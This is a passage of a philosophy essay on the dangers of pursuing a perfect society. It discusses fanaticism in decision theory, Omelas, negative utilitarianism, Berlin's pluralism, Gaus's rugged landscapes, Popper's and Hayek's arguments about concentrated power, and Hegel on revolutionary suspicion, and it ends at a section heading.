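In ordinary speech "fanatic" is mostly an insult. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas, 2019) points out that abolitionists and defenders of slavery used it of each other. Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for a precise claim about gambles. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the claim that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite amount of value, however large, there is some larger finite amount such that a chance of getting it with that probability is better than getting the original amount for certain.

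In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can pay for bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The research is better by that standard, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Many people find this absurd, and some philosophers reject expected value theory because of it.

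Wilkinson thinks that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse absurdities. In his example, saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain, and saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After enough of these steps, the chance of saving anyone becomes as small as you like. If each option is better than the one before, this last one must be better than saving one life for certain.

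Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a similar story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in return for a 0.1% cut in the probability that the ticket will work. The person accepts 50,000 such offers in an hour, ends up with less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything, and dies that night.

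Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of evaluating such offers has an unattractive feature. Reckless theories imply that trading a sure good for the final ticket is worthwhile. Timid theories imply that at some point a tiny loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

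The natural way to make a theory timid is to put a ceiling on how good things can get, and this ceiling would also make the leader stop. But the value of a good deed then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out that earlier generations faked the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, as they almost certainly are. Another would help only a few people, and only if the records are false. On a timid theory the second policy may be better, because a world with a wonderful past is already so near the ceiling that further improvements hardly count.

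Wilkinson finds it similarly odd that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a long shot to a safe option merely because they are unsure how well life went in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. Yet they may already know that they would stop preferring the long shot if they researched the question fully, whatever they discovered.

Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given a few modest assumptions, a reckless theory leads to "infinity obsession", the view that any chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite good for certain. The leader who never stops is infinity-obsessed in this sense. They also show that recklessness allows a gamble to be better than every one of its possible results, unless we give up an even more basic principle about comparing gambles. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney defends a possible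 compromise that leaves some long shots and safe options unranked.

Another objection to fanaticism, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that people live only once and won't face enough gambles for the long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, so even fanatical choices will pay off eventually. That may be true of donors who back thousands of unrelated projects, but it does not help the leader. His campaigns all depend on whether the goal can be reached, and if it can't, every one of them will fail.

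### When the result is certain

All this concerns uncertain results. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha to suppose that the result is certain. Alyosha is to imagine that he is designing human destiny and can make everyone happy and at peace in the end, but only by torturing one small child to death. Ivan asks whether he would agree to be the architect, and Alyosha quietly says no. Ivan then asks whether the people Alyosha was building for could accept happiness on those terms and stay happy for ever, and Alyosha says no again.

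Ivan was attacking religion rather than revolution. He had just described real cases of cruelty to children, including one in which a general had his hounds tear a boy apart in front of the boy's mother. Believers told him that such suffering would make sense in a final harmony, where the mother would embrace the general. Ivan replied that she might forgive the general for her own pain but had no right to forgive what he did to her son. That reply works equally well against a political harmony, since the happiness of later generations does nothing for the child.

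Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a city that depends on the same bargain. She said she took the idea from a passage by the American philosopher William James and had forgotten that Dostoevsky used it. Omelas is peaceful, prosperous and joyful, without a king, slaves or secret police. In a locked cellar room, a malnourished child of about ten sits in its own filth. Everyone in Omelas learns of the child when young, and learns that the city's happiness would end at once if anyone cleaned the child, fed it properly or even spoke to it kindly. Most people are horrified at first and then come to terms with it. A few leave, each alone, and never come back.

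Alyosha can refuse to build a happy world on a child's suffering, but the citizens of Omelas have inherited one, and they have only bad options. They can walk away, which ends their own part in the child's suffering but doesn't help the child, or they can rescue the child and ruin thousands of lives.

A defender of the bargain can point out that every real city contains more than one miserable child, so someone who leaves Omelas for an ordinary town may be moving to a place with more suffering. She can also say that our horror is a poor guide, because anyone who offers such a bargain in real life is lying or mistaken. Both points have force, but an ordinary town does not depend on its children's misery. Its people could help them tomorrow and the community would be no worse off, whereas Omelas gets its happiness by hurting the child. Readers who still side with Alyosha after accepting that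 the result is certain must object to the bargain for some reason other than the odds.

### Ending all suffering

Some reformers want only to end suffering. The strict form of this goal is negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering. The idea comes from Popper's formula, "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) attacks the theory in its title with the example of a ruler who can painlessly kill the whole human race. Under the theory, the ruler ought to do it, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. Smart thought that almost anyone would call the killing wicked. The plan would end human suffering for ever, so nobody can object that the goal was unreachable.

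Popper also had rules against tyranny and intolerance, which such a ruler would presumably break. Smart replied that people usually oppose even a kindly tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, which cannot happen if everyone is dead. He added that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would let it override the other rules. In this second reply, Smart assumed what he needed to show, because Popper could have given the rule against tyranny more weight.

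Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defends negative utilitarianism by showing that traditional utilitarianism can also justify killing everyone. If the aim is to produce as much happiness as possible, it would be right to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with slightly happier beings, even if the people killed already live in a paradise without suffering. Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. For example, animals capable of suffering might evolve again, and humans, if left alive, might find ways to help wild animals.

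Another defence is that people who want to minimise suffering should follow ordinary moral rules, including the rule against killing, because they will do less harm that way. Knutsson does not accept this defence, because killing everyone would still be *right* whenever it reduced suffering most, and it might be best for someone such as a president to be prepared to do it. He concludes only that Smart's objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. That seems correct, but it should not reassure anyone worried about rulers with a single goal, since it means that a ruler who maximises happiness could be just as dangerous.

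Other philosophers have changed the theory. Knutsson and Vinding describe views that put the duty to reduce suffering first but add rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, proposes reducing the frustration of needs, including the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, Häyry postpones the verdict until a fuller ethical analysis. These changes make the theory much less alarming, but they do so by making other things count besides suffering.

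### Bad odds or forbidden acts

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can say that Berlin's leader has the probabilities wrong. Nobody has good evidence that killing 10,000 people has a 1% chance of producing a perfect society. If the leader had initially put the chance that the goal was reachable at 1%, and still valued it at a billion lives, he would have stopped after about 230 campaigns instead of 688. He would never have started if he had put the chance at one in a thousand. Berlin himself argued this way when he warned that revolutions and wars seldom have the results people expect.

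The leader may also be overlooking the chance that a massacre would prevent the perfect society. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, discuss a stranger who demands money in return for a fantastic reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. They draw on an old reply to Pascal's argument for betting on God, that there may be other gods who punish people for making that bet. Similarly, a massacre with a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about the perfect society may be just as likely to prevent one that would otherwise have come.

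This answer covers most real cases, because no actual leader has had good grounds for confidence. But it depends on the leader's own estimates, which may come from flatterers and frightened officials. Correcting the odds also fails when the goal has unlimited worth. To reject the means, the leader would then have to put the goal's probability at exactly zero, or find that the chances for and against cancel exactly, and an honest person can seldom be sure of either. The answer also doesn't apply to Omelas, where success is certain.

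The alternative is that some acts are wrong whatever the odds. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, even to prevent more rights violations elsewhere. On this view the leader may not launch his first campaign, and he can know this without estimating anything. The arguments for fanaticism don't count against this view, because they are only about which gambles are better. Wilkinson's donor fails to save someone but kills nobody. Beckstead and Thomas say that their cases involve no rights violations, and they don't commit themselves to the view that people should always choose the best gamble.

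Rights also have difficulties. Every government takes decisions that will kill somebody, such as building a motorway, so a ban on all acts that might cause a death would make governing impossible. A ban on *deliberately* killing innocent people is more workable, but Berlin's leader, who already thinks that people resist him out of malice, can evade it by deciding that his victims are not innocent. And most people do not believe that killing one innocent person would be wrong if it were the only way to save a million. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

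Someone who believes in a perfect future could use that exception to justify any means, because to him failing to reach that future is a catastrophe. To prevent this, the exception has to cover only dangers that are close and that other people can verify. Berlin drew roughly this line when he allowed extreme measures in desperate situations but condemned mass killing for distant goals. He also thought there could be no compromise on certain practices, including slavery, gas chambers and torture for political good. A leader who refused to use those practices could still be badly wrong about the odds, but his mistakes would kill far fewer people.

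## Is a society without evil impossible, or only far away?

The anti-utopian argument begins with the claim that nobody can achieve a society without evil, which might be true for several reasons. The goal may be incoherent, like a round square. It may be coherent but demand more than people are willing to do or able to know. Or people could live happily in such a society but have no workable way to create it. Someone who learns that the goal is incoherent should give it up, but someone who only lacks a way to reach it has a reason to keep looking.

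### Whether all good things can exist together

Berlin argued that a perfect society is incoherent. In his 1988 address, published in The New York Review of Books, he said that nearly all the great philosophers he read as a student assumed that every real question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together like the pieces of a jigsaw. Reading Machiavelli shook Berlin's faith in this. Machiavelli wanted a state like the Roman Republic, which needed proud and forceful citizens, and he observed that people who lived by Christian humility would be trampled in it. He thought that nobody could combine the Christian virtues with the Roman ones, though he didn't call the Christian virtues false.

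Berlin believed that there are many real values and that some of them cannot be fully realised together, a view called value pluralism. His main example is liberty and equality. "Total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs," he wrote, because a society that lets the powerful do as they like cannot also protect the weak. Similarly, a judge cannot give an offender the full sentence he deserves and also show him mercy. Berlin called it a "conceptual truth" that some great goods exclude each other. He meant that the conflict comes from what the values are, so neither wealth nor better people would remove it. He replies to anyone who promises a world where liberty and equality never conflict that they must be using those words in a sense we don't know.

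The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that Berlin had defined liberty badly. If liberty means being free to do anything one might want, every law against murder takes some of it away. But nobody thinks a would-be murderer loses something valuable when the law stops him. Dworkin proposed that liberty is the freedom to do as you wish so long as you respect other people's rights. Under this definition, protecting the lambs takes no liberty from the wolves. He thought that other apparent conflicts between values might also disappear once we worked out what each value is and why it matters.

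Creon also got rid of his conflicts by redefining words, which is a reason to be wary of this method. Dworkin defends his definition by arguing that a good account of liberty should explain why liberty is worth having. That works well for laws against murder, but less well for taxes. Suppose a government rightly takes a third of a baker's income to feed the hungry. Dworkin can say that she has lost no liberty she was entitled to. But she still has fewer choices than before, and officials who believe she has lost nothing will probably be less careful about how much they take.

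Some of Berlin's examples don't depend on how we define political words. An artist may have to choose between painting a masterpiece and keeping his family out of poverty. That conflict comes from limited time and money, so it doesn't support a *conceptual* truth, but redefining art won't resolve it.

Even if Berlin is right that no society can have every good in full, it doesn't follow that every society must contain evil. A town that prefers planning to spontaneity has given something up, but nobody in it has to be cruel, and the idea of a country without murder is not contradictory. To rule out a society without evil, Berlin would need to point to choices in which people do wrong whatever they choose. He does mention Antigone's dilemma, and that of a man who can resist a tyrant only by sacrificing his parents or children. But both begin with a wrong that somebody else has done, and a society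 free of such wrongs might never face them.

Pluralism is also compatible with a society far better than any that exists. Jones (2022), in *Implications for Ideal Theory*, compares reformers to mountaineers who would be content with any of the world's peaks over 8,000 metres. Even if no single society is best, several may be free of the gravest injustices.

### The limits of human motives and knowledge

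Berlin liked to quote Immanuel Kant's remark that "out of the crooked timber of humanity no straight thing was ever made". In German, Kant wrote more cautiously that nothing *entirely* straight can be made from such wood. A review of Berlin's essays in The New York Review of Books traces the English wording to a 1929 lecture by the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who kept the qualification and wrote "nothing quite straight". Without that qualification, the remark sounds like a reason to give up on improvement.

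The sentence comes at the end of an argument about rulers in Kant's essay *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784). People abuse their freedom, so each of them needs a master who can make him obey the law. But the master is human too and needs a master of his own, and so do the members of any group put in charge. Kant concluded that a perfect solution is impossible and that nature requires only that we approach it. His argument therefore applies especially well to anyone who proposes to reform everyone else.

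Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who spent eight years in Soviet prisons and labour camps, made a similar point about enemies. In *The Gulag Archipelago* (1973–75), he wrote that the line between good and evil runs through every human heart, not between states, classes or parties, and that it moves in the course of a person's life. If evil people were a separate group, a government could end evil by removing them. Solzhenitsyn included himself, recalling his arrogance as an army officer and asking whether he might have become an executioner if he had joined the secret police as a student. He thought revolutions destroy the people who carry evil at the time, along with many who don't, and then inherit the evil itself. He believed nobody could drive evil out of the world, but each person could reduce it in himself.

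Solzhenitsyn's claim is a good reason to reject any plan to end evil by getting rid of a class or a race. It doesn't imply that everyone is equally dangerous, and a town is safer when its one serial killer is in prison. It also doesn't settle whether evil could ever end, since people might change.

Berlin thought that even successful reforms could not produce a final state, because every solution creates new needs and problems. Parents win greater freedom and comfort for their children, who forget the old troubles and face new ones caused by those changes. For example, better medicine lets more people live to ninety, and many of them then need care. Marxists told Berlin that a classless society would solve its new problems peacefully as they arose, but he called this "metaphysical optimism" and said there was no historical evidence for it. Few of the children would give up the medicine, though,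 and Berlin's argument against a final state doesn't show that they are no better off than their parents.

Inventions also change what a good society would be. Jones points out that a right to healthcare made little sense when doctors could cure almost nothing, and that freedom of the press became an issue only once the press existed. A defender of a distant ideal therefore has to know roughly what science and the economy will be like when people reach it. Jones doubts that anyone can know this, and cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which predictions of political events five years ahead were little better than chance.

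### Why small steps may not get there

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether reformers need a picture of the ideal. Ideal theory asks what a fully just society would be like. John Rawls, its most influential defender, thought that it gives reformers a long-term goal. The economist Amartya Sen replied that we can compare two mountains without knowing which is the world's highest, and that people could see that slavery was unjust without a theory of perfect justice. Rawls's defenders answer that reformers who only pursue the nearest improvement may get stuck far short of a just society, like a climber who takes the nearest slope and ends up on a foothill.

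Economists had already found that being closer to an ideal is not always better. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for perfect efficiency, meeting the others may make matters worse. Suppose that a chemical company has a monopoly and pollutes a river for free. An ideal economy would have neither problem. But a monopolist keeps prices high by producing less, so breaking up the company would lead to more chemicals and a dirtier river. A government that cannot control the pollution might do better to leave the monopoly alone.

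The American philosopher Gerald Gaus built a general model of this difficulty in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), using the idea of a "rugged landscape" from evolutionary biology. Each point in the landscape is a possible society, neighbouring points have similar institutions, and height measures justice. If institutions worked independently, the landscape would be one smooth mountain, and a society that kept moving uphill would reach the top. But courts, markets and elections affect one another, so the landscape has many peaks, and a society that only moves uphill can get stuck on a low one.

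In a reply to his critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that leaves the supply of public goods to officials and nearly everything else to the market. A democratic socialist gives it 50 points out of 100. In her ideal society, citizens would vote on public goods, incomes and jobs. Putting public goods to a vote would be a step towards that ideal, but the score might fall to 40 because the rich would dominate the voting. Letting officials set incomes might raise the score to 60, but it would lead away from the ideal of self-government. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice".

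In a harsher case, gradual reform can stall completely. Suppose a country is considering new courts, new taxes and new schools, each designed to work with the other two. The scores in this example are invented.

| Reforms adopted | Actual score | Score to expect from the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | |
| Any one | 40 | |
| Any two | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 100 | 20 |

A cautious reformer tries the new courts, sees the score drop from 50 to 40 and reverses the change. The same thing happens with the taxes and the schools. She stays at 50 permanently, although the best society is only three changes away. She could introduce the reforms in six different orders, but every order passes through 40 and 30.

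A bolder reformer introduces all three reforms at once, expecting to double the score from 50 to 100. But each reform alone lowers the score by 10 points, and two together lower it by 20, so the obvious prediction is that all three will lower it by 30, to 20. To expect 100, he must believe that combining all three adds another 80 points, which no smaller experiment can reveal. People know what 50 is like because they live there, and they can find out about 40 by trying one reform, but they have the least evidence for the estimate that matters most, 100.

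Suppose he thinks the result will be either 100 or 20, with no way back. If *p* is the probability of 100, the leap is better on average than staying at 50 when

100p + 20(1 − p) > 50,

which means that *p* must be above 37.5%. If the country has already adopted two of the reforms and can't undo them, he compares the leap with 30 instead, and *p* only has to be above 12.5%. A leader who puts the chance at 20% would therefore refuse to begin, but would go on if he found himself two-thirds of the way. Were the reforms easy to reverse, the leap would be a cheap experiment, but a country can't easily restore a legal system it has dismantled.

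Gaus adds that the goal may move. "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes," he writes, because people learn how unfamiliar institutions work only by getting close to them. He compares the search to product design, in which a sensible manufacturer assigns most teams to small improvements and a few to long shots. His political equivalent is an open society in which groups with different ideas of justice learn from one another. What looks like a step backwards to one group may look like progress to another that classifies institutions differently, so a society with several points of view is less likely to get stuck. But the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) notes that the members of such a society will also disagree about what they are looking for.

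My invented scores cannot show how often gradual reform stalls. 

In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) simulated reformers moving across grids of 33 by 33 possible societies, where neighbouring societies never differed sharply in value. Problem-solvers always moved to the best neighbouring society and stopped when none was better. Ideal-seekers moved to the best of the three neighbours closest to the ideal. Only 35% of the problem-solvers reached the ideal, though the average problem-solver ended in a society with about 73% of its value. All the ideal-seekers reached it, but about one step in six took them to a worse society. If each step took a generation, about one generation in six would live through a decline.

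The researchers then removed some of the squares, to represent societies that nobody could bring about. On average, 67% of the ideal-seekers now reached the ideal, compared with 31% of the problem-solvers. But 6% of the ideal-seekers ended up worse off than they began, and none of the problem-solvers did. With a third of the squares missing, only 39% of the ideal-seekers succeeded and 13% finished below their starting point. These results support having an ideal. But as Hankins and colleagues say, the test favoured the ideal-seekers, because they always knew where the ideal was and it never moved. Gaus's main objection is that real reformers don't know where the ideal is or whether it will move.

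### A standard that nobody will meet

Estlund (2021) argues that a common objection to demanding theories of justice rests on a confusion between "will not" and "cannot". The objection is that people will never live up to these theories, that nobody has a duty to do what he can't do, and that the theories must therefore be false. On Estlund's account, people are able to do something if they would probably succeed by trying and not giving up. A man who is too selfish to stop dumping rubbish on his neighbour's land is able to stop, and his selfishness is no excuse. In the same way, a correct standard of justice might condemn every society that will ever exist. In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund claims only that justice could be out of reach, not that it is. He also thinks that understanding justice could be valuable even if it gave us no practical guidance.

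Estlund's argument doesn't justify acting as if people will meet the standard. Philosophers illustrate this with Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a certain book. He ought to accept the job and write the review, but if he accepts he will never write it, so it would be better for him to refuse. Similarly, perhaps a society ought to abolish its prisons and live without crime, but it shouldn't abolish them if people will keep robbing each other. Jones describes the opposite mistake, in which a government tries to make everyone comply and resorts to draconian surveillance. An anti-utopian can therefore accept Estlund's conclusion about what justice is and still oppose any attempt to enforce it in full.

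Readers of Plato's *Republic* have long disagreed about whether he was offering a standard of this kind, a practical plan or a warning. In the dialogue, written around 375 BC, Socrates describes Kallipolis, a city where philosophers rule, the guardians own no private property, and the citizens learn a "noble lie" that justifies their division into classes. *Utopianism and Plato's Republic* (Kippes, 2025) sets out the main interpretations. Many readers take the city as a serious proposal, and Popper thought Plato wanted to be the philosopher-king himself. Leo Strauss and Allan Bloom took it as a warning. Bloom pointed out that the founders would have to expel everyone over ten, and concluded that Plato wanted to calm people's anger at imperfect governments by showing what perfect justice would require.

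Kippes rejects both readings. He argues that Kallipolis can't be a model, partly because Socrates himself predicts that it will decay, and partly because its ordinary citizens obey reasons they don't understand and so never learn to govern themselves. But he thinks the ideal of self-government survives the city's failure. He also notes that Socrates first describes a simple, healthy city, which his companion Glaucon complains is fit for pigs. The city needs guardians and censorship only once Socrates adds the luxuries Glaucon wants. Kippes thinks people always imagine the ideal from within their own circumstances, even though they are trying to see beyond them.

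The argument from decay is weak, since a city can be planned even if it will last only a few centuries, and Socrates says that his city would be difficult rather than impossible to create. The argument about self-government is stronger and applies to more than Plato. If a good society is one whose members govern themselves, a ruler can't create it by making them obey, however much power he has. People might still reach it through education and persuasion.

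### Impossibility or overconfidence

The anti-utopian argument can hold even if the goal is possible. Suppose that the three reforms have a 10% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise score 20, but a leader puts the chance at 90%. He expects an average score of 92. The true average is 28, far below the 50 that people already had. The society he wants is coherent and people could live in it, but his overconfidence leads him to take a gamble he should have refused. Someone who wants an impossible society but judges the odds realistically will usually stop early or never begin, unless she thinks the goal justifies any sacrifice.

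Berlin's work supports this weaker version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he once wrote that the nearest thing to a common thread in his work was distrust of anyone who claims infallible knowledge of how people behave or ought to behave. A critic who relies on this distrust doesn't have to prove that a perfect society is incoherent, and an example of an ideal that people achieved after others had called it impossible doesn't by itself refute her.

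The weaker version also leaves room for ideals. Jones thinks having none is a loss, because we then can't tell whether an improvement today will rule out a better one later. He compares this to a medical student who wants to treat the poor but would defeat that purpose by leaving her course to volunteer full-time at a homeless shelter. He suggests that people may hold their ideals as they hold a religious faith, without expecting a whole society to adopt them. The argument does not apply to someone who holds an ideal in this way and changes course when the results are bad.

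Utopians aren't the only people who can be overconfident. A finance minister may be just as sure of a small tax reform, but she will do less damage if she is wrong, and her successor can repeal the reform. Anti-utopians can be overconfident too. If experts can hardly predict politics five years ahead, nobody can confidently say that human beings will never live without war.

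## Why does the pursuit of perfection concentrate power, and what follows?

A leader who is too confident about his perfect society can do little harm until he controls other people. In his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argued that a utopian will come to need that control even if he starts out wanting only to persuade.

### Popper's argument

Popper rejected the view that a rational politician must start from a blueprint of the best society. The view seems to follow from an idea he thought many sensible people accept, that an action is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to some end. Popper objected that science can't determine the end. An engineer can use physics to work out how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not to decide which to build. Social science can't determine the ideal state either, so people will disagree about it and no experiment will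 settle the disagreement.

He expected these disagreements to resemble religious ones. Scientists who disagree can wait for more evidence, but utopians can't start work until somebody has fixed the goal, so each must "win over, or else crush" the others. Winning once isn't enough, because the work takes a long time and people's ideas will change, especially while society is changing around them. If they choose a new goal halfway, the steps they have already taken may lead away from it, and all the sacrifices will have been for nothing. To keep the goal constant, the utopians have to silence critics and stamp out even the memory of other ideals, which might attract people again. They end up claiming to be all-knowing as well as all-powerful.

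Popper did not say that political ideals are unreachable. He pointed out that people had once called it impossible to suppress crime without tyranny.

### How far each step holds

Popper was right that we can't choose our ends scientifically, but this is equally true of ends he approved of. No experiment can prove that a government ought to cure disease. He also admitted that argument can help people choose their aims, and he tried to do this in his own lecture. The lack of a scientific proof explains why a disagreement may last, but not why anyone would fight over it.

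The comparison with religion is meant to supply that explanation, but it works only for some utopias. Catholics and Protestants whose ancestors fought the Thirty Years' War now share German towns because each church can pursue most of its aims among its own members. Nozick similarly proposed a framework of many utopian communities with different ideals, which people could join or leave as they liked. A utopian whose design has to include the whole country can't accept that arrangement.

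Whether the aim must stay constant depends on when the benefits arrive. If a government builds free schools and then free hospitals on the way to a distant ideal, and the next generation loses interest, the country still has its schools and hospitals. But when reforms pay off only as a set, like the courts, taxes and schools that Gaus's cautious reformer kept reversing, the aim must stay constant until the whole set is finished. An election held after two of the three reforms would probably end the project, so leaders would be most tempted to cancel elections at that point.

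Planners are tempted to concentrate power even when their plan is popular. Suppose the plan takes five generations, and each has an 80% chance of keeping to it. The chance that all five do is about 33%. Raising that to 90% would require each generation to have about a 98% chance of keeping to the plan, and free discussion rarely produces so much agreement.

Popper thought violence was the only way to prevent a change of mind, but he counted propaganda as violence. *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018) objects that this misdescribes the danger. If a regime conditions people until they sincerely agree with it, they have lost their freedom of thought, although nobody has hurt them. There are also ways to make an aim last without silencing anybody. The German constitution of 1949 puts human dignity and democracy beyond amendment, and Germans remain free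 to say that this was a mistake. A utopian can also accept the risk that his successors will abandon the aim, and Popper's argument is strong only against one who refuses to take that risk.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse raised a different difficulty in *Historical Laws* (1959). Popper had treated Marx as a maker of blueprints, but Marx left only a brief outline of the first institutions that socialism would need. The Bolsheviks therefore had little guidance about how to run Russia when they took over in 1917, yet they concentrated power very quickly, so a movement can evidently become a dictatorship without a detailed design.

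### If everyone agreed on the ideal

Popper argued that voting for the same ideal wouldn't permanently end the conflict between rivals, because agreement doesn't last. Suppose that 90% of voters approve a plan in a free election, that none of them ever changes their mind, and that the young people who gradually replace them split evenly. Support will have fallen to 50% by the time the last of the original voters dies. The leaders must then either let people change the plan or stop them.

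If leaders let people change the aim, democracy blocks the violent conclusion, but only because the leaders no longer hold the aim constant. Sweden's Social Democrats did this. They had spoken since the 1920s of making the country a "people's home" and governed almost without a break from 1932 to 1976, and they left office when they lost the election.

People who vote for a utopia are protected from it only while they can still vote against it. Popper called the possibility that voters could vote to give up this power the "paradox of democracy". In a passage in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025), James Kierstead and Michael Johnston trace his concern to the German parliament's vote to hand power to Hitler's cabinet.

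### Who gets promoted

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued that concentrated power would not stay with the idealists who had gathered it. In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that the worst people would rise in a system like the Nazi state, whoever founded it. Many people at the time thought that the Nazi state was vicious because thugs happened to have founded it, and that decent people could run a similar system for the common good.

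A ruler who wants to plan a whole society needs many supporters with the same values. Hayek thought this favours the worst people for three reasons. Educated people differ more in their tastes and opinions, so the largest group that agrees will have low standards. The ruler can enlarge this group by recruiting gullible people, who will accept any creed they hear loudly and often enough. He can unite his followers most easily by giving them an enemy, since people agree more readily on whom they hate than on what they want to build.

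The claim about education now looks weak. Eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee conference of 1942, where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, held doctorates. The claim about enemies is more convincing, and it helps explain how a movement for universal happiness can devote so much energy to hatred.

Hayek's best argument is that a state pursuing one overriding purpose tends to promote unscrupulous officials. Such a state has work that most people would hate to do, such as spying, deceiving the public and running camps. Decent officials refuse it or do it badly, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Max Weber had argued in 1919 that a leader depends on the motives of his following, and Hayek adds a reason to expect those motives to get worse.

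A small preference for unscrupulous officials at each promotion is enough to fill the senior ranks with them. Suppose that one junior official in ten is unscrupulous, and that unscrupulous officials are three times as likely as the others to win each promotion. The ratio of unscrupulous officials to others starts at 1 to 9 and triples at every level. After three promotions they make up 75% of the officials at that rank, and after four they make up 90%. This can happen without anyone becoming a worse person, and while the leader still sincerely believes in the ideal.

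One objection is that many governments have planned their economies without losing their democracies. Britain's Labour government nationalised coal, the railways and steel after 1945, and left office when it lost the 1951 election. India adopted five-year plans in 1951 and has held competitive elections ever since, apart from a period of emergency rule in the 1970s. Hayek conceded that even the war had moved Britain only slightly towards totalitarianism. In a 1956 foreword he replied that planning changes people's character slowly, over one or two generations. More than two have now passed, though Britain didn't fully test this claim because it sold most of the nationalised industries in the 1980s and 1990s. But Hayek had also warned that planners would soon have to choose between dictatorship and giving up their plans, and Labour governments went for years at a time without doing either.

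None of these countries put the whole of social life under one purpose, and their planners needed accountants more than people willing to be cruel. A narrower version of his argument still holds. Unscrupulous people will have an advantage where the state requires cruelty, but this is just as true of a military dictatorship with no vision of the future.

### Why suspicion becomes guilt

The selection process Hayek described fills a government with people willing to persecute. Hegel had already tried to explain why a revolution for universal freedom would need persecutors at all. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), he described citizens who no longer think of themselves as nobles, priests or guild members. Each claims to want what everyone wants and will obey only laws he has made himself, not laws made by a representative. But particular people must carry out any decision, which leaves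 everyone else with only a small share in it. No government can therefore be the will of all. In Hegel's view, it is merely the faction that won, and its opponents can always accuse it of stealing power from the people.

Citizens who think like this can't build lasting institutions, because any institution would give somebody a special role. All they can do together is destroy. Hegel wrote that the resulting deaths have no more significance than "cleaving a head of cabbage".

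The government meanwhile fears people who secretly oppose it. Their opposition is only an intention, so there may be no act to prove it, and suspicion takes the place of proof. Hegel explained this more simply in *The Philosophy of History*, which his students compiled from his lectures. Robespierre made virtue the highest political principle, and Hegel believed he was sincere. But virtue is an inner disposition, which a court can't inspect. A citizen who has broken no law can still be suspected of lacking virtue, and he has no way to prove otherwise. The French assembly's Law of Suspects, passed in September 1793, allowed arrests on much this basis.

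Bourke (2022), in *Hegel and the French Revolution*, stresses that the revolutionaries had abolished the social bodies through which people used to cooperate, and the branches of government that might have restrained one another. That left them nothing to govern with except force. Bourke also shows that Hegel called the Revolution a sunrise and admired its attempt to govern by principles, but thought that people could not abolish their history all at once.

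Hegel's revolutionaries don't have a detailed plan for society. Leaders who do have one, and think it perfect, gain another reason for suspicion whenever it fails. Suppose an official believes there is a 5% chance that someone will sabotage a new factory and a 30% chance that its design is faulty, and that either would certainly stop it from working. If the factory fails, he should put the chance of sabotage at about 15%. If he had instead believed the design was almost perfect, with only a 0.1% chance of a fault, he should put the chance of sabotage at about 98%.

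| Chance of a faulty design, as he sees it | Chance of sabotage before the failure | Chance of sabotage after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 98% |

The second official reasons correctly, but from too much faith in the plan. He has no more evidence of sabotage than the first official and is no more paranoid. In 1928 Soviet prosecutors put 53 mining engineers and managers on trial for wrecking, blaming them for accidents and breakdowns in the coalfields. Engineers elsewhere could see from the verdicts how dangerous it was to report a fault.

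Rulers without ideals also see plots everywhere, often because the plots are real. In Hegel's account, Napoleon dismissed the men of abstract principle when he took over, and mistrust gave way to "respect and fear". Napoleon was at least as powerful as Robespierre, but he needed obedience more than inner virtue. One case proves little, particularly since Napoleon also employed a large secret police. Still, it suggests that an unchecked ruler who doesn't ask people to be pure can feel secure with fewer victims.

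### What the planner cannot know

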